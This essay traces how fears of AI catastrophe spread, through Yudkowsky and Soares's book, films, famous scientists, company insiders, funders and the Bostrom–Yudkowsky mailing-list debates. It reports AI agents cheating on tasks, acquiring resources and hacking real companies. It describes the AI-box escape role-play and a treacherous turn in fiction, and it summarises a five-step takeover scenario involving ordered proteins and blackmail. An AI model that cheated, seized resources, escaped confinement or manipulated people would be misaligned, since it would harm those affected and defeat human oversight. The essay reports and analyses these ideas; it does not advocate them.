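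The book's reviews varied widely. Stephen Marche wrote in the New York Times that it reminded him of a Scientology manual, and that reading it felt like being stuck with annoying students who had just tried magic mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that the authors were sincere but "just wrong", and had not made a scientific case. Tom Whipple, the science editor of the London Times, found their claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome they predicted. Steven Levy of Wired felt that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but couldn't be certain the authors were wrong.

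Nobody appears to have announced how many copies the book has sold. The publisher had told Soares that 10,000 advance orders would give it a good chance of making the bestseller list, and that 20,000 "would be a big deal". These targets suggest that a book can make the list with sales in the low tens of thousands, or fewer. Samin printed about that many copies of the Harry Potter novel in Russian. The Apple Books page shows only 78 ratings, though most readers don't rate books and many buy them elsewhere.

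The book's reach went beyond its sales. In a first-anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list some of the people who praised the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Bengio, who had once said that people worried about AI because they read too much science fiction. Representative Brad Sherman also held the book up in Congress in January 2026, according to the post. We can't tell from this whether the book changed any votes, but few authors get that kind of publicity.

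The authors spend much of the post on what AI did in the meantime. By March 2026, they write, Anthropic's model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In the months around the Hugging Face hack, groups of OpenAI agents also worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events look much like the early part of the book's story. They support the claims that companies can't fully control the AI they grow and that agents will seek resources. They do not show that a more capable system would kill everyone, which is the claim most critics dispute.

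Events, as well as the book, helped spread the argument. Gioino reports that Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soares found the hacking of Hugging Face encouraging because the public could see part of his argument borne out and nobody seemed to have suffered permanent damage.

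The book did put its authors in a good position when that happened. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested organising colleagues instead, but was later glad that Coxon had ignored the advice. That month the news site Zeteo published essays from both sides of the debate. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) made the case for alarm, and the editor introduced Soares as the co-author of a bestseller. Much of the recent publicity has gone to Soares rather than to Yudkowsky, so Soares should get some of the credit.

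### Does Yudkowsky's certainty put people off?

Yudkowsky needs to persuade officials, scientists and ordinary voters, and his manner may be wrong for all of them. Kevin Roose of the New York Times recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%. Soares can be just as startling, and told the podcast's host that he could imagine supporting airstrikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

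Jeremy Williams, who writes the environmental blog The Earthbound Report, is a good example of the kind of reader the book risks losing. He says in his November 2026 review that he found the title so hyperbolic that he ruled the book out and left a free copy unread. When he did read it, he enjoyed it and understood machine learning better, but its "cocksure confidence" frustrated him. He didn't see why a superintelligence would necessarily want to consume everything, and he thought books like this polarise people.

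Taymon Beal, a commenter on LessWrong, complained that when critics point out holes in the book's argument, its supporters ask them to apply a lower standard rather than correcting the message themselves. Opponents may then decide they are hearing "tribal yelling".

Still, Williams eventually read the book, because he kept seeing it mentioned and people he respected thought it was worth reading. A milder book might not have come up so often. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on LessWrong before publication, expresses surprise at how many people put their names to such a blunt title. Readers discussing the post added that praise from respected people counts for more when the title sounds like the work of a crank.

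The praise was often more cautious than the book. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a sober book about "very real risks", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that the issue demanded attention. In their praise, neither said that everyone will die. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less certain of its main claim. Soares had hoped for roughly this response, in which people could sound moderate by agreeing with half of what he and Yudkowsky said, even though that half was still alarming.

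In *Today might be my last birthday*, an activist reports that the endorsements have made it easier to get people's attention, including people in government. The post also credits a public statement by leading scientists and Hinton's Nobel Prize, so the book was one of several things that helped.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also less fatalistic than their title may suggest to a reader who overlooks the word "if". They are nearly certain about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods, but not that anybody will build one. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he stopped paying into his pension a decade ago, but he insists that the outcome isn't inevitable.

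### Did existing followers inflate the launch?

Yudkowsky's followers tried to make the book a bestseller. In his announcement, Soares explained that advance orders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the list. Early orders also affect how many copies a publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. He asked readers to order early and to ask any famous friends for endorsements. One person who ordered called it a cheap way to buy "lightcone-control-in-expectation-points", meaning a slightly better chance of a good future for the whole reachable universe.

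The campaign went well beyond that post. A supporter wrote *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the effective altruism forum. *yams's shortform* announced an online conversation between Soares and Tim Urban for people who had ordered the book, and said MIRI might give copies to reading groups. *mrpalmtree19's shortform* discussed leaving copies in the small free libraries outside people's homes. mrpalmtree19, a fan and former Christian, worried about looking like a missionary and decided to leave no more than one copy in each library.

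The book's place on the bestseller list is therefore poor evidence that the general public was eager for it. A few thousand committed people ordering within the same few months can greatly increase a book's first-week sales. A member of MIRI's staff has also acknowledged that *AI 2027*, a scenario another group published free online five months before the book, had more visible impact at first.

But this was an ordinary publicity campaign, and nothing suggests that anyone bought copies in bulk to manipulate the bestseller list. Publishers encourage advance orders because these lead to bigger print runs and better displays, so more strangers see the book. Yudkowsky's followers also couldn't make the New Yorker name the book one of the best of the year or make Sherman take it to Congress.

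The objection also implies that Yudkowsky's earlier work mattered. He had those followers because he had spent years writing essays and a very long novel for them. When he wanted to reach everyone else, thousands of people were ready to help.

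## The case that others did more: films, famous scientists, company insiders and funders

Many people who worry about AI have never read any of the four writers. They may have learned of the idea from a film, a headline about Stephen Hawking, or a post by someone who had just left an AI company. Some critics say that rich donors did more than any author to get people to take the danger seriously.

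### Films

*The Terminator* came out in 1984, two years before *Engines of Creation*. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends killer robots after the survivors. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released in 1968, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Cinema audiences saw a machine resist being switched off 46 years before Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that one would have reasons to do so.

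Few books reach as many people as these films did. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. (That figure tells us little about films, since people also read the news on social media.)

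Films are also often the first thing people think of when they hear the term "AI". *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) describes a 2017 study of 22 people who had attended a Go match between a human and a machine. When researchers asked what they thought of the term, most talked about science fiction films and mentioned Skynet, HAL or the machines in *The Matrix*.

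But a film can be memorable without changing what anyone believes. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this in an experiment they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Half the sample first answered questions about which science fiction they had seen, to bring it to mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

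Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this group was small. When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

This is good evidence that campaigners can't frighten the public just by mentioning *The Terminator*. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves, because a reminder in a survey is minor compared with decades of watching them, and the researchers had no comparison group who had grown up without films about killer robots. Heavy viewers might also have been wary of technology before they saw the films. The questions were about weapons, which people can dislike without expecting machines to take over.

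Newspaper coverage also suggests that films don't fully explain the worry about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed about thirty years of New York Times articles. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but they also saw signs of a growing belief that people might soon be able to build dangerous AI. *The Terminator* can't easily explain this growth, which came long after the film's release.

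The fear in the films also differs from the one in Bostrom's book. Bostrom's paperclip machine, unlike Skynet, isn't hostile to people. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that Hollywood turned the singularity into a story about malevolent robots, and that critics then attacked film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses. Films made almost everyone familiar with the image of a machine turning on its makers, but gave them little reason to expect it. They also made the subject easy to laugh at, which is part of why Bostrom's respectability mattered.

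### Hawking, Musk and the letter of 2015

Even the scientists who wanted people to take the danger seriously began with a film. In April 2014 Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent headlined *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, after the Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever.

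They argued briefly that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described is possible. The resulting machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

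The article compares AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. The authors doubted that people would just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, but thought this was more or less how people were treating AI.

Hawking's essay reached people who didn't follow the subject. On 22 April Eugene Wei quoted it on his blog under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*. In October The Daily Dot wrote in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* that the essay had "made waves this spring".

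The article came out before *Superintelligence*, but it was not independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It credits Good and Vinge with the ideas and doesn't name Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but it says that little serious research was happening outside four nonprofit institutes. One was Bostrom's and another was Yudkowsky's. Tegmark had recently co-founded the third, the Future of Life Institute. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to the fourth, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it announced the article. Hawking's fame got the warning noticed, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent more than ten years building the field he was asking people to support.

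Musk was blunter when an audience member asked him about AI at an MIT symposium on 24 October 2014. He said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also compared developing it to summoning a demon, a remark Time carried in Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, Musk added that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. People could remember these comparisons without learning why AI might be dangerous.

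Tegmark, who is not one of the four writers compared here, also has a good claim to credit. He co-wrote the Hawking article, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico, and circulated the open letter that followed in January 2015. Scientific American said that Hawking, Gates and Musk were all responding to his initiative, but that seems overstated, since Musk was answering a question when he made his remark at MIT.

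The letter was four paragraphs long and called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. A separate twelve-page document listed research priorities, including the question of how to keep control of a superintelligence. More than 150 people signed at first, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Oren Etzioni, who thought the media was treating his field unfairly by dwelling on the risks. Tegmark had found wording that both sides could accept, which helped bring researchers into the discussion.

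### ChatGPT, Hinton and a single sentence

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the public its first chance to try a capable AI. People could now see for themselves that machines could hold a conversation or write an essay. Most of the warnings that followed in 2023 had been made before, but far more people were prepared to listen to them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed research on existential risk from AI in *AI and Ethics*, quote its question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us. The letter's argument would have been familiar to readers of Bostrom.

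Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner, and that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Critics had been able to dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher and Hawking as a physicist, but Hinton was harder to dismiss because he understood neural networks and was speaking against his own life's work.

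Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman all signed. The statement does not specify how AI might kill people, how likely this is or what anyone should do about it, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It was also short enough for officials and journalists to repeat in full, unlike Bostrom's book-length argument.

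Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The center also helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed it, but by then state legislators had taken up a worry from Yudkowsky's essays.

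Famous people spoke out in 2023 as AI was becoming much better, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Hinton changed his mind after the technology improved, and this gave the warning an authority it had lacked. But readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky already knew the dangers that he and the other signatories warned about. The events of 2023 are therefore stronger evidence that these famous people spread the idea than that they supplied it.

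### Jacob Coxon and the autumn of 2026

The largest burst of attention so far followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an almost unknown researcher who had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Forlini (2026) reported that the announcement had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September.

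Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

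None of this was new to researchers. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But the figures were new to most other people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares them to an imagined warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers who heard that would want to get off the plane, though researchers may use such a number to express great uncertainty about something nobody has done before.

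Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators.

Lichtenberg asks why Coxon's warning spread when others hadn't, and comparing them is as close as we get to an experiment. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained in a post that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and it got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about a million views in 48 hours. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people see it, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Coxon's argument wasn't obviously better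 than theirs, so something else must explain most of the difference.

One likely reason is that people who doubted a machine would ever break into computer systems unasked now had several examples to consider. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of real companies, including Hugging Face, and Marks mentioned such break-ins when he backed Coxon. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) pointed readers to a story about AI agents hacking without human input.

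Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. When Hinton left Google, they were hardly a political issue. By early 2026 most Americans opposed more of them, largely because of electricity bills, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Many people were therefore already angry with the AI industry when Coxon told them it might kill them.

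The attention may also have attracted more attention. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. A lucky start can be enough to begin one. Lichtenberg adds that a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 150 million views don't make Coxon any more likely to be right than Sharma was.

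Lichtenberg's explanation leaves out all four writers, and it can probably account for the size of the audience without them. The break-ins and electricity bills can explain why people listened in September, but not why a young researcher at an AI company already believed that AI might kill everyone. Coxon spoke to Soares before he resigned, and what he said publicly was close to what Yudkowsky had been telling his readers for two decades.

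### The funded network

Some of the field's critics argue that people came to believe in the danger because a well-funded network recruited them, gave them jobs and surrounded them with others who believed in it.

The most careful version is a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four things that hold it together:

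- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- competitions with cash prizes

University clubs, forums, career advice and AI companies support one another. A student might join a club and read the forums, choose a career on the advice they find there, and go to work for an AI company. They might read research on the same forums in their spare time, and eventually notice that the community's ideas are shaping what journalists and officials think.

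Funding also helped spread these ideas. Ahmed and colleagues give particular weight to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund made grants in 2022 to many of the organisations and people promoting them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Public interest explains some of this growth, but the guide attributes much of it to active recruiting and training. The charity has an interest in saying so because recruiting is its work, but the field's critics also emphasise organised effort, which lends the claim some support.

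The study by Ahmed and colleagues is also consistent with the case for the writers, because one of the first things its imagined student does is read *Superintelligence*. A network needs ideas to teach its recruits, and its donors had to hear about the danger from somebody before they funded anything. The timing also fits the funding explanation poorly, since the idea reached its largest audiences after Bankman-Fried's fund had gone. His exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Money explains much of how there came to be a thousand specialists for journalists to call, but less of the journalists' interest in calling them.

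### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studies present-day harms, and Émile Torres argue that seven movements form a single bundle of ideas, which led people to try to build general AI in the first place. They coined the name "TESCREAL" from the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper from Gebru's research institute, the bundle grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their engineering objection that products are made safe by testing them for a defined use, and nobody has defined what a general AI is for.

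Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the fear of AI grew out of the hope for it. Believers wanted superintelligent AI to create a paradise among the stars, but as it came closer, some of them began to worry that it would turn on its makers and destroy the paradise too. Yudkowsky is one of those who worry, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks the danger is very small. Torres considers their views closely related, though they disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

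The thesis can explain why many of the people who most fear superhuman AI have worked hard to build it. It also fits the four writers' histories. Bostrom was an Extropian, Kurzweil made the singularity famous, and Yudkowsky originally planned to build a superhuman AI himself.

This argument, however, does little to weaken the case for the writers. If Gebru and Torres are right, the writers both popularised a fear and helped to inspire the technology that people are afraid of. Torres's own evidence suggests that Kurzweil's writing had this influence. In Torres (2026), *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, they recall that his book *The Singularity Is Near* first horrified them and then convinced them that nothing could stop the technology. Ten years later they were working as a research assistant on his next book on the subject. They also quote a New York Times profile in which Dario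 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, enthuses to a friend about *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007.

The bundle is also too loose to show where the fear came from. People outside it reached similar conclusions, some of them long before it existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before effective altruism began, that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer".

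Critics of the network also question its standards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their own uncertainties or limitations. This was a small pilot in which one person coded all the papers, and Navaie did not code other AI papers for comparison.

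Bareis and colleagues are harsher, finding many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in the 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI that they reviewed. Some of the papers assumed that machines would become conscious, which neither Bostrom's argument nor Yudkowsky's requires. But the reviewers included only peer-reviewed articles, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their criticism of the academic literature is fair, but they largely didn't test the most influential versions of the argument.

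Ian Duncan, a software engineer, made this kind of criticism of Coxon's supporters in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He argues that nobody can judge the warning without knowing about the rationalist community, whose former members work in the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them. He describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people sat in a darkening hall and the organiser told them he didn't think they were going to make it. Readers may reasonably want to know that many of the people warning them share friends, employers and even a holiday. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence, such as the break-ins.

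### Do AI companies gain from talk of doom?

A simpler suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may hear only the claim about power. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took it for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the episode a psy-op, according to Duncan.

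Coxon had expected this objection. In the post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he insisted that it was "not a marketing stunt" and wrote that many executives toned down their fears for the press. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a strong answer for Coxon, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

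In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow the development of AI. Companies don't usually advertise a product by asking for help to slow its development. A sceptic could answer that a general slowdown would benefit whichever company was already ahead, but this would mean that a great many employees either knew about the plan or were deceived by it.

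A better reply is that the AI companies cannot have invented the fear to sell their products, because it is older than they are. Wiener and Good gave their warnings in the 1960s, Yudkowsky had turned to the problem of making AI safe by 2001, and Bostrom had defined existential risk by 2002. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. When Hawking and Musk took up the warning in 2014, many leading AI researchers were playing it down.

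The companies may still have used the fear once it existed. Altman's signature on the extinction statement made it bigger news, whatever his reasons for signing, and a warning from a product's maker gets more attention than one from a philosopher. But some of what the companies write about catastrophe is routine disclosure to investors. Nolan points out that a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to tell investors about the risks, perhaps including existential ones.

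## Who took ideas from whom

The fear of AI is older than the four writers and the AI companies. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists the significant new arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk that he could find from 1863 to 1993, before Bostrom or Yudkowsky had published anything on the subject. He concluded that the ideas had not appeared "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men", but had changed and multiplied over many decades as people passed them on. Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute at the time, so one might have expected him to give individual thinkers more credit. When a reader asked whether the exercise had been worth the time, he answered that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

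If he is right, we have to decide whether to credit the person who formulated an argument or the person who popularised it, because they were often different people.

### The earlier thinkers

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines were evolving with people's help and would eventually make humans "the inferior race". He recommended destroying every machine. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected a faster change. He said in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control.

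I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before the paper that people usually cite. He already thought that it might end in utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Norbert Wiener, whom Muehlhauser leaves out, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for anyone to interfere, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really wanted.

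In 1988 Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued for building them quickly anyway, because a culture without them would eventually meet a plague or an asteroid it couldn't handle. In 1993 Vernor Vinge explained why locking up a superintelligence would probably fail. He asked readers to imagine jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Within a few years of its own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to its escape.

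Some of the other ideas appeared earlier in fiction. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots with orders to guard people from harm take over every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a computer program fakes its own death to gather strength in secret, much like Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Much of the argument in *Superintelligence* was therefore in print by 1993, though in pieces. Muehlhauser makes the pieces look more alike than they were by labelling them with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's terms. A treacherous turn in an old novel is much easier to spot after somebody has named the idea and explained why a machine with almost any goal might attempt one.

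### Debts to Vinge, Moravec and Drexler

Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from Vinge. Burden et al. trace it to John von Neumann in the 1950s, but say it became popular only with Vinge's 1993 essay. Kurzweil discusses both men in *The Singularity Is Near*.

Moravec's influence on Kurzweil is harder to measure. Moravec had been comparing computers with brains since the 1970s, and in 1998 he estimated the brain's capacity from the retina. Robot-vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to do a retina's job, and the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he put its capacity at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil discusses this estimate in his 2005 book, but adopts a figure a hundred times higher to be cautious. He also mentions that Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) had reached a similar conclusion to Kurzweil's own first book. He presents Moravec more as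 a fellow discoverer than as a teacher, which may be fair, since computer prices were public information.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) names Vinge and then Kurzweil as popularisers of the singularity. He immediately drops the word, partly because of its techno-utopian overtones, and says that his case doesn't depend on extrapolating curves. In 2003, however, he had cited Kurzweil and Moravec together for the claim that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades.

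Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took from Drexler a fear of nanotechnology, which at first made them want AI sooner. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* on advanced nanotechnology, which he thought a superintelligence would probably develop, with uses from ending disease to disarming a nuclear power. He feared that people would use it in war or terrorism. A superintelligence built first could protect them, but if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible".

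Yudkowsky's timeline was shorter. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, an email from March 1999, quotes a forecast, apparently Yudkowsky's, that put "nanowar" before 2015 and superhuman AI at about 2020. The email proposes moving to Mars, and complains that the forecaster overestimates the danger of nanotechnology and underestimates the threat from superhuman minds. Yudkowsky later came to emphasise that threat himself.

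### The Extropian mailing list

The Extropians' mailing list started in 1991, and Bostrom joined it in 1996. Ough counts Yudkowsky and Drexler as Extropians too, and says that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. According to Muehlhauser, members proposed many ideas on the list that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public, but subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. In the public messages, Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree about much less than their books suggest.

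In December 1998 Yudkowsky, then 19, expected a superintelligence to discover what was right and act on it. Bostrom, a 25-year-old doctoral student, was not at all certain that it would do either. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind might recognise what is good without any motive to do it. He wanted programmers to build in "strong moral drives", including a high value on human survival.

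Yudkowsky (1998) called that "exactly the wrong answer". He thought an AI should look for the correct values instead of starting with a fixed set that its makers might have got wrong. He warned that a superintelligence with a clumsy definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He gave such controls a 1% chance of leading to paradise.

They argued again the following February. Bostrom wrote that, by definition, a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: FAQ Additions* that this was wrong, and that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because it was only a product of evolution. Two days later, in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, he added that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all. Bostrom (1999) replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action,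 so anything intelligent must have goals. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still has to know he is trying to defeat the enemy.

In these messages, Bostrom was already defending the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a machine would protect its goals, while Yudkowsky was arguing against both. This counts against the assumption that Yudkowsky had the ideas and Bostrom made them respectable.

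Yudkowsky saw before Bostrom did that programmers could make disastrous mistakes in writing down what they wanted. On 28 February Bostrom wrote that unintended consequences could be "easily avoided" by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. By 2014 he thought this was very hard, because a machine might know exactly what its makers meant and be indifferent to it. He said that how to make it care was an open question.

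Yudkowsky and Bostrom each moved towards the other's position. In June 2001, two and a half years after rejecting built-in values, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a design for a machine whose central goal is friendliness. We can't tell from the messages whether Bostrom had persuaded him. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI should do what the programmers were *trying* to tell it, and correct for their errors. Bostrom credits this idea to Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, although it closely resembles what Bostrom had told the list in 1999.

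### From the mailing list to *Superintelligence*

By 2003 Bostrom was citing Yudkowsky, referring to *Creating Friendly AI* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He also cited Yudkowsky's 2002 "AI box" experiment, a role-play that tested Vinge's argument about jailers. Yudkowsky played an AI that could communicate only by text, and he persuaded the volunteer acting as its jailer to let it out.

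Bostrom then brought Yudkowsky into academic publishing. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press, contains two chapters by Yudkowsky. One covers the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. The other is 38 pages on AI and includes the comparison of the village idiot with Einstein that Bostrom later borrowed.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge handbook. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses whether machines could have moral status as well as how to make them safe. Ough saw this kind of collaboration as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering the universities.

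In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks sixty people for discussions that clarified his thinking. Yudkowsky and Drexler are both on the list, and he thanks Drexler a second time for advice or research help. Kurzweil is not on it. (Elon Musk is, so Musk had already talked to Bostrom when he recommended the book to the public.) The bibliography has nine works by Yudkowsky, and the index gives a rough idea of how much space each thinker gets:

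| Thinker | Pages in the main text | Pages in the endnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 11 | 6 |
| Turing | 5 | 3 |
| Drexler | 1 | 4 |
| Vinge | 2 | 1 |
| Kurzweil | 1 | 2 |
| Moravec | 1 | 2 |
| Good | 1 | 0 |

Page counts can be a misleading measure of influence. Good has only one page, yet his idea of an intelligence explosion underlies much of the book. Six of Yudkowsky's pages cover a single proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Even so, Yudkowsky has far more pages than any other entry in the table.

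Bostrom also drew on work by people outside the four. Burden et al. credit the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with an earlier version of instrumental convergence. Omohundro presented some of this work in 2007 at the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil had helped to start.

A scenario in *Superintelligence* about how an AI might take over shows how closely the debts could overlap. Bostrom took it from Yudkowsky:

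1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into whatever shapes it needs.
2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order and deliver them.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sounds from a speaker.
5. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, until it has molecular nanotechnology.

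The last step uses Drexler's technology. Drexler warned in 1986 of what replicators might do to the living world, whereas in Yudkowsky's story an AI orders tiny machines by post to use as equipment.

### The paperclip machine

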